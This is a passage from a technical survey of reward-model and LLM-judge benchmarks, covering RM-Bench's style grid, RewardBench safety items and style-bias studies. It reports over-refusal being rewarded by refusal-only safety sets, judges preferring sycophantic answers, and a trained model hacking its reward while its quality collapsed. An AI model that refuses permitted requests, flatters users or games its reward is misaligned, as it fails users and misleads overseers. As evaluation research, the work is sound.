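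RewardBench can't detect this because it has only one version of each refusal. PairRM, for example, preferred the offensive answer in 99 of RewardBench's 100 offensive pairs and was right on 95.2% of the harmless prompts. Both results could come from a preference for compliance or from a preference for longer answers.

Some cues remain in RM-Bench. GPT-4o wrote both answers to each harmless prompt but only the refusals for the harmful ones, where an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers. An evaluator that favours GPT-4o's style therefore has an advantage on the harmful prompts. The instructions for refusing the harmless prompts also required GPT-4o to begin with a fixed apology, so those refusals vary less in phrasing than in length.

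Refusals are probably shorter than compliant answers, but comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers hides much of the difference. In the most elaborate style, chosen safety answers average 385 tokens and rejected ones 438. Both groups mix refusals with compliant answers, since the chosen answers include refusals to harmful prompts and full answers to harmless ones, and the rejected answers are a similar mixture. If refusals have the same average length in both groups, and so do compliant answers, these averages imply about 320 tokens for a refusal and 504 for a compliant answer. An evaluator that favours long answers would still tend to choose the compliant one.

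### RewardBench 2 leaves them out

Each of the 450 safety items in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 instead compares one chosen answer, which at least partly declines the request, with three that comply. The researchers describe no corresponding set where complying is right, so an evaluator that always preferred the refusal would apparently score close to 100%.

In other respects the new items are more carefully made. Malik and colleagues adapted the prompts and the rules for judging compliance from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline, and the rules accept a partial refusal where that is appropriate. They also checked every item by hand and dropped several categories where people disagree about what a model should do. Some disagreement is still unavoidable. For example, one prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and not everyone would agree with the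 benchmark that the correct answer is to refuse.

Most newer models refused these requests, so Malik and colleagues used a pool of twelve models, including some very small ones and an uncensored one, and added answers from models they had instructed to misbehave. The harmful answers may therefore be worse written than the refusals, which would give evaluators another cue.

The best published safety score is 96.9, by a Skywork reward model. Without harmless prompts, it is hard to tell how much of a high score comes from good judgement and how much from a preference for refusals. The same uncertainty affects advice about training data. Reward models built on Tülu 3 8B scored 81.1 on safety after training on Tülu preference data and 88.0 after training on Skywork's. Malik and colleagues conclude that the Skywork data is particularly helpful for safety, which may be true, but data that only taught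 the model to prefer refusals would produce the same gain.

Low scores are ambiguous too. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.1 as prompted judges, possibly because they were more willing to accept a compliant answer. Malik and colleagues also note that the providers' own filters may have blocked some of the requests.

Researchers still use both benchmarks, and *Beyond Rubrics* reported safety scores on each in June 2026. The two scores aren't interchangeable, because an evaluator that refuses too readily loses a few points on RewardBench and apparently none on RewardBench 2.

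### Pairs where both answers refuse, or neither does

Even with a perfectly balanced set of look-alike prompts, an evaluator could get every pair right by deciding whether each request is harmful and checking which answer refuses, without assessing anything else in the answers. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones is a real skill, but users also care whether a refusal is clear and whether an answer to a harmless question is correct.

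Testing this requires pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply, but one is better. For the bank request, one refusal might explain the problem and suggest a legitimate alternative, while the other lectures the user. For the Battlefield question, both answers might comply but only one describe the game accurately. An evaluator couldn't pick the better answer in either pair just by recognising a refusal. RM-Bench already has three refusals for each harmful prompt, but it compares them only with harmful answers, not with one another.

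Such pairs would be harder to label, because people disagree about how much a refusal should explain. RewardBench's builders avoided some borderline cases for a similar reason. They removed a chat pair about severe abdominal pain because it overlapped with refusal behaviour. The better answer in that pair gave advice, but only after saying that it came from a language model and not a doctor. An evaluator that only reacts to the phrasing of refusals would probably get that pair wrong.

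## RM-Bench: every right and wrong answer written in three styles

RM-Bench also uses its three styles for chat, math and code, where the evaluator picks the correct answer instead of deciding whether to refuse. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues pair a right answer with a wrong one in three ways: both share a style, the right one looks better, or the wrong one looks better. The differences in accuracy across these cases show how much the evaluator relies on style.

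### How the answers are written

The released benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 529 for math, 228 for code and 441 for safety. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, except for the harmful answers in the safety section. In the other sections, the label therefore can't depend on who wrote the answer, whereas it did in much of RewardBench.

RM-Bench introduces errors differently in each domain. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer AlpacaEval prompts that involve factual knowledge. They then showed it 23 examples of sentences with a planted mistake and told it to put the same kind of mistake into its own answer. (One example gives the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two.) People checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained an error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed. This left 183 prompts. The published chat scores are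 consistent with that number, although the released version has only 129.

GPT-4o made the errors in the math and code answers itself. It answered each problem several times with some randomness, and Liu and colleagues kept one right and one wrong answer, judged by the known solution or unit tests. They dropped problems that GPT-4o always or never solved. In one code task, the program must return the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The failing program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15.

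GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with markdown, so its original answers are the most elaborate style. GPT-4o then removed the markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. The table gives the average lengths in tokens.

| Answers | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, chosen | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Chat, rejected | 40 | 406 | 489 |
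| Math, chosen | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Math, rejected | 321 | 504 | 720 |
| Code, chosen | 503 | 628 | 664 |
| Code, rejected | 488 | 623 | 658 |

Within each style, the chosen and rejected answers have almost the same average length in math and code. In chat, the detailed rejected answers are about 16% longer than the detailed chosen ones, so an evaluator that prefers longer answers loses some accuracy even when the styles match.

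The difference in length between styles also varies by domain. A concise chat answer is a tenth as long as the markdown version, but a concise code answer is three quarters as long. Removing the markdown from the math answers shortened them by 30%, so the rewriting probably removed some text as well as the markup. The benchmark therefore can't fully separate a preference for markdown from a preference for length.

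### The grid

Liu and colleagues compare all three versions of the chosen answer with all three versions of the rejected answer, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average of the three diagonal cells, where the styles match, and hard accuracy is the average of the three cells where the rejected answer has the more elaborate style. The overall score averages all nine cells within each domain, then weights the four domains equally.

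Consider an evaluator that reads only style and prefers the more elaborate answer. It gets the easy cells right and the hard cells wrong, and it ties on the diagonal. If a tie earns half a point, its average is

(3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × 0) / 9 = 50%

An evaluator that always prefers the plainer answer also gets 50%, with its easy and hard scores swapped. The same holds for any fixed ranking of the styles, because each combination of two different styles occurs twice, once with the favoured style on the right answer and once with it on the wrong one. (The scoring code that Liu and colleagues released counts an exact tie as a mistake, which would lower the average to 33%, but reward models rarely give two different texts exactly the same score.)

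Picking the longer answer is a slightly different rule, since lengths vary within a style. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) found that this rule scores 46.8% on RM-Bench, probably in part because wrong answers in chat tend to be longer. Picking the shorter answer would score about 53%, so the design leaves little to gain from length alone.

Most evaluators respond to both content and style. Suppose a reward model gives the right answer 1.0 more points than the wrong one for its content, and adds a bonus of 1.5 points for each step up in style. The chosen answer's lead is then:

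| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | +1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| **Chosen: detailed** | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Chosen: markdown** | +4.0 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

The model gets all the easy and normal cells right and all the hard ones wrong, for an average of 67%. Without the style bonus it would score 100%. Even with the bonus, it would score 100% on a test in which the better answer was always at least as elaborate as the worse one, so such a test would not reveal the bonus.

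A style preference alone can't produce an average accuracy above 50%, but it can occasionally help a model that also judges content. Suppose that, on content alone, a model scores the right answer 1.0 higher on 60% of prompts and the wrong answer 0.2 higher on the other 40%. With no style preference, its accuracy is 60% in every cell. A bonus of 0.3 per style step corrects its mistakes in the easy cells and overturns no correct verdicts in the hard ones, so its average accuracy rises to 73%. This seems uncommon in practice. For all 36 models in the full results that Liu and colleagues published, the average of easy and hard accuracy is below normal accuracy, which suggests that style preferences lowered every model's overall score.

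### The first results

In 2024, Skywork Reward Llama 3.1 8B had the best average of the reward models, at 70.1%, but it scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Of the 36 models, 26 scored below 50% on the hard comparisons.

| Evaluator | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only style (calculated) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B reward model, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |
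| Skywork Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 69.1 | 63.5 | 46.6 | 59.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Tülu model in the second row rates answers almost entirely on style. Its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models' answers. Its 87% score on the easy comparisons would look respectable if they were the whole benchmark.

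Skywork and StableLM have the same hard accuracy for different reasons. Skywork is much more accurate when the styles match, but it loses 28 points when the wrong answer is more elaborate, while StableLM loses 17. Low hard accuracy can come from weak judgement of content, a strong preference for style, or both, so readers need the normal accuracy to interpret it.

Weak judgement also gives a style preference more influence. Skywork's normal accuracy was 80.0% in chat but only 56.9% in code, so it could barely tell a working program from a broken one. When an evaluator scores the content of two answers almost equally, a small style bonus is enough to decide the verdict. Skywork's hard accuracy in code was 30.7%, which reflects weak judgement of code as well as style bias.

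Averaging across domains can hide a style preference. In chat, StableLM scored 94.0% on easy comparisons and 29.5% on hard ones, which shows a strong preference for elaborate answers. In math it had the opposite preference, scoring 48.3% on easy comparisons and 61.6% on hard ones. The two preferences partly cancel in the overall scores, so StableLM looks less sensitive to style than it is.

### Later scores

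These results are now out of date. Liu and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, as a prompted judge. It scored 85.28% overall and 80.24% on the hard comparisons. In math, its hard accuracy (93.0%) was almost the same as its average (93.6%), as one would expect from a judge that works out the problem and ignores the presentation. In chat, it averaged 84.2% but scored only 72.6% on the hard comparisons.

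Reward models have improved even more. The strongest model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has the best published result, scoring 97.6% on easy, 96.9% on normal and 93.5% on hard comparisons, an average of 96.0%. Its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

Among the smaller models in the same series, the gains came mostly on normal and hard comparisons. From the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 version to the 8-billion one, easy accuracy rose only from 90.3% to 91.9%, while normal accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.7% and hard accuracy from 54.8% to 70.1%. A benchmark made only of easy comparisons would have shown almost no difference between these models.

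Scores from October 2026 suggest that the benchmark still separates some evaluators. Nandakishore measured 92.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 reward model, compared with 72.6% for Qwen3-32B and 67.6% for Qwen3-8B as judges. The judges had at most 64 tokens for a reply, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a judge could do with more tokens to reason. For the best reward models, though, a score of 96% leaves little room to measure further progress.

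### Why reversing the cue is not enough

An easier way to expose a style preference is to test only hard comparisons. The adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, does roughly this. Of LLMBar's 419 pairs, 319 are adversarial and 100 are "natural" pairs from existing datasets.

The largest adversarial subset, called Neighbor, has 134 pairs. For each instruction, Zeng and colleagues searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction, with a cap on similarity so that the two didn't mean the same thing. The rejected answer is a stronger writer's response to this neighbouring instruction, so it tends to be more polished but does the wrong task. For other subsets, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction or an unhelpful answer, and the researchers wrote 46 pairs by hand.

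They then removed the machine-made pairs that ChatGPT-based evaluators mostly judged correctly, and checked the rest by hand to make sure one answer was objectively better.

Scores fell sharply on these pairs. GPT-4 with a simple prompt got 93.5% on the natural pairs and 64.2% on Neighbor. Starling-RM-34B, an open reward model that Lambert and colleagues tested on LLMBar as part of RewardBench, got 91.0% on the natural pairs and 31.3% on Neighbor, or 42 pairs out of 134. A score that far below 50% is good evidence that some feature of the rejected answers raised their scores.

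The strength of that attraction is much harder to estimate, because the natural and adversarial pairs use different instructions and only the adversarial ones were filtered against ChatGPT. The fall from 91.0% to 31.3% therefore reflects harder instructions and deliberate selection as well as polish. RM-Bench avoids this problem by keeping the prompt and the content of each answer the same and changing only the style, as far as the rewriting allows.

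High scores on reversed pairs are also ambiguous, since an evaluator can get them just by favouring plainer answers. This may have happened with some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. A Tülu 2.5 DPO model and SOLAR had the two highest hard scores, 69.6% and 69.4%, but did worse on the easy comparisons (53.6% and 57.5%), so they favoured plainer answers in at least some domains.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) produced the same pattern on purpose. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, on about 74,500 preference pairs, then retrained it with less weight on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and more weight on pairs where the rejected answer was longer.

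| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Reweighted by length | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The model's hard accuracy rose by 30 points because it switched from preferring elaborate answers to preferring plain ones. Its judgement of content was, if anything, slightly worse. This was a single training run, but changes that large in both hard and easy accuracy are unlikely to be noise.

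Wang and colleagues proposed a less crude method, which estimates how each training pair affects the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons and weights the pair accordingly. Averaged over five runs, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and normal accuracy fell by 1.5. Removing part of a style preference should have roughly this effect, moving the easy and hard scores towards the normal one. The fall in easy accuracy isn't necessarily a loss, because some of the earlier correct verdicts had depended on style.

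### Predicting the results of training

Developers mostly want a reward model that will train a good language model, so a benchmark is more useful if its scores predict how well the trained model performs. Liu and colleagues tested this with four Tülu 2.5 reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the language models that other researchers had trained with them. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the language models' performance on math, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51).

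This evidence is weaker than it looks. The p-values are consistent with twelve data points, as four reward models and three kinds of task would give. With twelve independent points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so the two overlap heavily. But the points aren't independent, because each reward model contributes three of them. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code. Their reason is that code answers tend to share one style, but a choice like this makes it easier to find a correlation.

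A larger experiment gives some reason for doubt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the results. Five of the nine also appear in the RM-Bench results:

| Reward model | RM-Bench average | Chatbot Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 1176 |
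| Nemotron 340B Reward | 69.5 | 1172 |
| Llama 3 OffsetBias 8B | 69.0 | 1200 |
| InternLM2 20B Reward | 68.3 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 7B Reward | 67.1 | 1204 |

The original Llama model scored 1178, so training with the reward model that ranked highest on RM-Bench brought no visible gain, while training with the lowest of the five brought the largest. Five models within three points of each other are too few and too close to establish a negative relationship, and the voters may like elaborate answers, a preference RM-Bench tries to discount. But the comparison makes it hard to justify choosing a reward model because of a small lead on RM-Bench.

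Reward models with similar benchmark scores can also lead to very different results when used for training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that reason in text before giving a verdict and had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The language model trained with one of them collapsed in quality even as the reward it received kept rising. RM-Bench wasn't among the three benchmarks, so this is a warning about accuracy scores in general.

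### Natural mistakes and the limits of three styles

Frick and colleagues also built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, part of which pairs right and wrong answers from the same model without rewriting either. They took prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers and drew 32 answers to each prompt from one of four models. They dropped prompts where nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong, then sampled pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the rest.

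They argue that planted errors may look different from a model's natural errors. This concern applies to RM-Bench's chat pairs, where an evaluator might learn to spot a clumsy insertion, but much less to its math and code pairs. Pairs of natural answers are also closer to a reward model's inputs in training, when it has to choose among several attempts by the same model.

However, using the same model doesn't balance length. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, a baseline that always picks the longer answer scored 50% on the math pairs but 31% on the code pairs, so the longer answer usually had the wrong program. Picking the shorter answer would score about 69% on the code pairs, higher than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the published comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 54% with one prompt and 52% with another. Longer answers may really fail more often, but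 a developer who wants to know whether an evaluator understands code needs a test that it can't pass just by picking the shorter answer. RM-Bench's crossed design comes closer to that, but it requires rewriting the answers.

Crossing styles balances only the features that the builders chose to vary. Liu and colleagues note that one Tülu reward model strongly preferred code with no explanation, and that other reward models might respond to stock phrases such as "think step by step". RM-Bench doesn't vary either of these features, or how confident or warm an answer sounds. It also uses markdown only in its longer answers.

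GPT-4o wrote nearly all the text, but as a judge it can't gain by favouring its own writing when it wrote both answers. In the comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it scored 73.1%, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 74.5%. A more serious concern is that the benchmark covers only the mistakes and formatting habits of a 2024 model. An evaluator that spots GPT-4o's wrong answers in all three styles could still miss a subtler mistake by a newer model, or be swayed by a style that GPT-4o never used. Liu and colleagues planned to add answers from other models, which would be fairly easy because each new model only has to answer the prompts and rewrite its own answers.

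## Rewriting an answer to change one feature at a time

RM-Bench varies length and markdown, but evaluators may also respond to jargon, flattery or vagueness. Researchers can test for this by comparing an answer with a rewritten version that has more of one feature and is otherwise the same. Neither version is designed to be better, so the test measures the evaluator's preference rather than its accuracy. To judge whether that preference is a fault, researchers have to compare it with what people prefer.

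### Models' preferences and people's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The paper compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so that any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting would affect both.

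They chose questions to suit the feature. The sycophancy questions express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions ask about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a worse one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The study uses two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

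miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority

Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one higher in 60.1%. On average across the five features, their rankings differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs.

A 50% split is the right target only if people are indifferent to the feature. The models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but the human majority preferred it just as often, and the models disagreed with that majority in only 12.6% of pairs. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%.

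People's liking for structure may depend on the rewrite, though. Soumik's two annotators, for example, only slightly favoured markdown over plain prose. Asking GPT-4o for a more structured answer may improve its organisation as well as add lists. (The published prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a misprint, since two equally structured answers would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.)

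The reward models failed more clearly on jargon. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%, and the models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the pairs. Two unrelated sets of choices with those averages would differ in about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices on jargon seem to have been unrelated to people's. Always choosing the version with less jargon would have differed from people's choices in only 20.9% of pairs.

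When prompted to act as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People preferred it in about 50%, and the reward models were close to that.

The human annotators agreed least on length, and only slightly more on sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues drop ties and three-way splits, then score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote. Length scored 71.9%, so the three annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Random votes would be unanimous 25% of the time. The average of 33.7% still shows that people tended to prefer the shorter answer, but the majority verdict on any one pair is weak evidence of which answer people prefer, so even an evaluator with the average person's taste would often disagree with it.

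That may explain a puzzling result from retraining. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of a feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. Their preference for longer answers fell by 15 points, but disagreement on length fell by only 3, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is within the margin of error, but we would expect disagreement to rise when a model is trained out of a preference that people share.

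### Taking the formatting out

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead collected answers that already contained a format, such as bold type or a list, and removed it. This gave 200 pairs per format, with the two answers in each pair meant to differ only in that format. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the formatted version, with a tie counting as half.

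| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX Llama 3 8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias Llama 3 8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

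GPT-4 Turbo favored every format, but the other evaluators differed in which formats they favored. ArmoRM almost always favored bold type, showed no preference for or against lists, and gave lower scores to answers with links. A single "formatting bias" score would hide these differences, and so would a benchmark that adds several kinds of markdown at once, as RM-Bench does.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to reduce several biases other than formatting. Its preference for bold type is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger (84.0% against 68.5%), so reducing some biases evidently doesn't protect against others.

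Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result. This is reasonable for bold type, because it can be removed without changing the words. It is less convincing for links, which may be useful to the reader, and no people judged these pairs. They did compare human and GPT-4 preferences in existing datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, bold type appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of the others. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. But the two datasets contain different answers, and stronger models may use more bold type, so the comparison can't show how much of either gap comes from the formatting.

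Very little training data is needed to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs without bold type or lists, and it preferred bold answers in 57.5% of the test pairs. They then added pairs, equal to 0.7% of the data, in which the chosen answer had bold type and the rejected answer was the same text without it. This raised the figure to 88.0%. The same proportion of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. The original data had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 500 examples were enough.

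### Cancelling the rewriter's traces

A program can delete the markup for bold type without changing anything else, but changing most features requires a language model. When told to change one thing, language models also fix spelling and tidy the text, and an evaluator may respond to those changes instead of the intended one.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to start with a consonant. A reward model scored one review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe", at −7.6 and its rewrite, which began "Great to see some", at −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the two-point difference can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

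The remedy is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the original feature, and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o put "It was" back at the start of the review, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling and only one starts with a vowel, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero.

The general argument assumes that a score is the sum of two parts. One part, *f*, depends on the feature. The other, *e*, depends on whatever else the rewriter might disturb:

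original, with the feature: *f*₁ + *e*₀

rewrite, without the feature: *f*₀ + *e*₁

rewrite of the rewrite, with the feature again: *f*₁ + *e*₂

The true effect of the feature is *f*₁ − *f*₀. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives (*f*₁ − *f*₀) + (*e*₀ − *e*₁), which misstates the effect whenever rewriting itself tends to raise or lower the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives (*f*₁ − *f*₀) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁). If adding and removing the feature leave the same traces on average, *e*₂ − *e*₁ averages zero over many answers. For an answer that starts without the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it.

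Reber and colleagues confirmed this by varying the number of typos. Estimates based on the original reviews or on a single rewrite moved further from zero as typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60.

With real reward models, double rewriting showed a much smaller effect of length than simply comparing long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison, in which the longer answers also differ in other ways. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote twice and their reward models still preferred the longer answer nearly twice as often as people did.

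The method doesn't work if the feature doesn't suit the text. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original answer asks whether the user wants to fold clothes so that they are always the same size or perfectly square. This question is neutral, so GPT-4o had no negative sentiment to restore and invented some. After two rewrites for sentiment, the answer asks about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

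### Can length change while the content stays the same?

Double rewriting cancels only the changes that the rewriter makes in both directions. If the rewriter adds facts when lengthening an answer and drops them when shortening it, the two versions differ in content as well as length, and the measured effect of length includes the effect of the difference in content.

Making an answer longer can also add information. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. In their example, the original sentence says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A reader might reasonably prefer it for the extra information.

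Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, assume that careful editing can change an answer's length without changing its meaning. They lengthen answers with filler, redundant wording and repeated sentences, then use an automatic classifier to check that the meaning is the same. This check doesn't establish whether people would agree.

Chen and colleagues audited public benchmarks and also put that question to three annotators. Each annotator read a scientific sentence, an edited version and the evidence behind them, without knowing which version was the edit. They then said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. The table covers the edits meant to leave the claim unchanged. Agreement is the average share of sentence pairs on which two annotators gave the same answer.

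| Edit | Sentence pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 20 | 1.000 |
| More formal register | 55 | 0.976 |
| Order of clauses | 23 | 0.971 |
| Padding | 59 | 0.689 |
| Elaboration | 33 | 0.404 |

Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude any type of edit with agreement below 0.75, so they dropped both types that add length.

One cause was that the model writing the edits had padded sentences with filler such as "as is well known" and "in practice". Inserting "as is well known" adds the claim that something is well known, which the evidence didn't show. In a first batch of 46 length edits, the majority thought that 67.4% had changed how much the sentence claimed. Three revisions of the prompt failed to stop the model from using such phrases. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list cut the figure to 10.9%.

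Agreement still didn't improve (it went from 0.601 to 0.572), because the annotators now disagreed about edits that explained a term already in the sentence, such as expanding "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator thought the edit had changed the strength of the claim in 32 of the 46 pairs, while the other two almost never did. That annotator had agreed well with the others on the main set, so carelessness probably isn't the explanation. The instructions didn't cover whether describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it, and the right rule isn't obvious.

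The test was strict because the annotators were looking for overstatement such as "as is well known", which someone choosing the more helpful of two chat answers might not care about. But the edits were small, since the prompt limited the change in length to 10%. Doubling the length of an answer gives a model far more room to add claims. Formatting and register can apparently change while the content stays fixed, but a change in length can at best keep the content approximately the same.

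### Padding only the weaker answer

An extra claim does less harm in an answer that is already wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether length can mislead a judge. Its benchmark has 2,092 questions, each with a correct answer and a version in which GPT-4o planted one error. GPT-4o then roughly doubled the length of the wrong answer only. A judge passes if it picks the correct answer both before and after the padding.

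Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 92.9% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85.3%, GPT-4o on 62.0% and GPT-4o mini on 51.0%. GPT-4o had picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time before the wrong answers were padded, so the padding caused most of its failures.

GPT-4o appeared to have almost no length bias in Soumik's test, where the padded and unpadded answers had the same content. Li and colleagues' results may differ because of how they padded answers. They based their padding on a prompt that allows redundant phrasing, but also further examples and elaborations of points already made, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive as well as longer. The labels are still correct after this padding, but a judge's choice of the wrong answer doesn't show that length alone caused the error.

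Requiring a correct verdict on both versions also limits the score of a judge with the opposite bias. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on the padded pairs alone. If the correct answer were the shorter one in about half of the unpadded pairs, that judge would get both versions right only about 50% of the time. That is still a generous score for a judge that never reads the answers, and GPT-4o mini barely beat it.

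Li and colleagues also padded the wrong answers in JudgeBench, by about half their length, but chose not to pad answers in RewardBench or MT-Bench. Each JudgeBench pair has a single writer, and the labels are objective, so they stay correct after padding. In RewardBench and MT-Bench, padding would mix the difference in length with existing stylistic differences between models. Where a label records a human preference, padding could also make it wrong, because people voted on the original answers and might have voted differently on the padded ones.

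### Checking a rewritten pair

Length is the simplest feature to check. When an edit is meant to change something else, a program can reject any rewrite whose length differs too much from the original's. Chen and colleagues allowed a 10% difference, and Li and colleagues allowed 20% when polishing an answer's style. The published prompts in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* set no such limit for jargon, and the paper's example grows from nine words to fifteen, so an evaluator that prefers the jargon version could be responding to its length. When length is the feature being tested, the rewrite needs a target range instead. Li and colleagues regenerated any padded answer that was less than 1.7 or more than 2.3 times as long as the original.

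The facts also need checking, because instructing a model to preserve them isn't enough. Chen and colleagues first ran the program that looks for forbidden phrases. They then asked a second model, from a different developer than the model that wrote the edit, separate questions about whether the two sentences contained the same numbers, referred to the same things and had the same findings. The judges being tested came from a third group of models, so no model assessed its own family's work.

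A checking model can miss the same problems as the writer, so people should make the final judgment. They shouldn't know which version is the edit or what kind of edit it is, and the two versions should appear in random order. Chen and colleagues also had annotators quote the words that went beyond the evidence, which let them trace disagreements to particular phrases. They set their threshold on plain agreement rather than kappa, which corrects for chance, because kappa can be very low when annotators give the same answer for nearly every item. For the register edits, agreement was 0.976 but kappa was 0.324.

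Finally, a test needs some edits that *should* change the verdict, since a judge that always gave the same verdict would look perfectly robust on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for each of seven judges so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges changed their verdicts on 3% of the formatting edits and 5% of the register edits, but on only 32% of the edits that made a claim broader or stronger than its evidence and 21% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

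## Showing each pair in both orders

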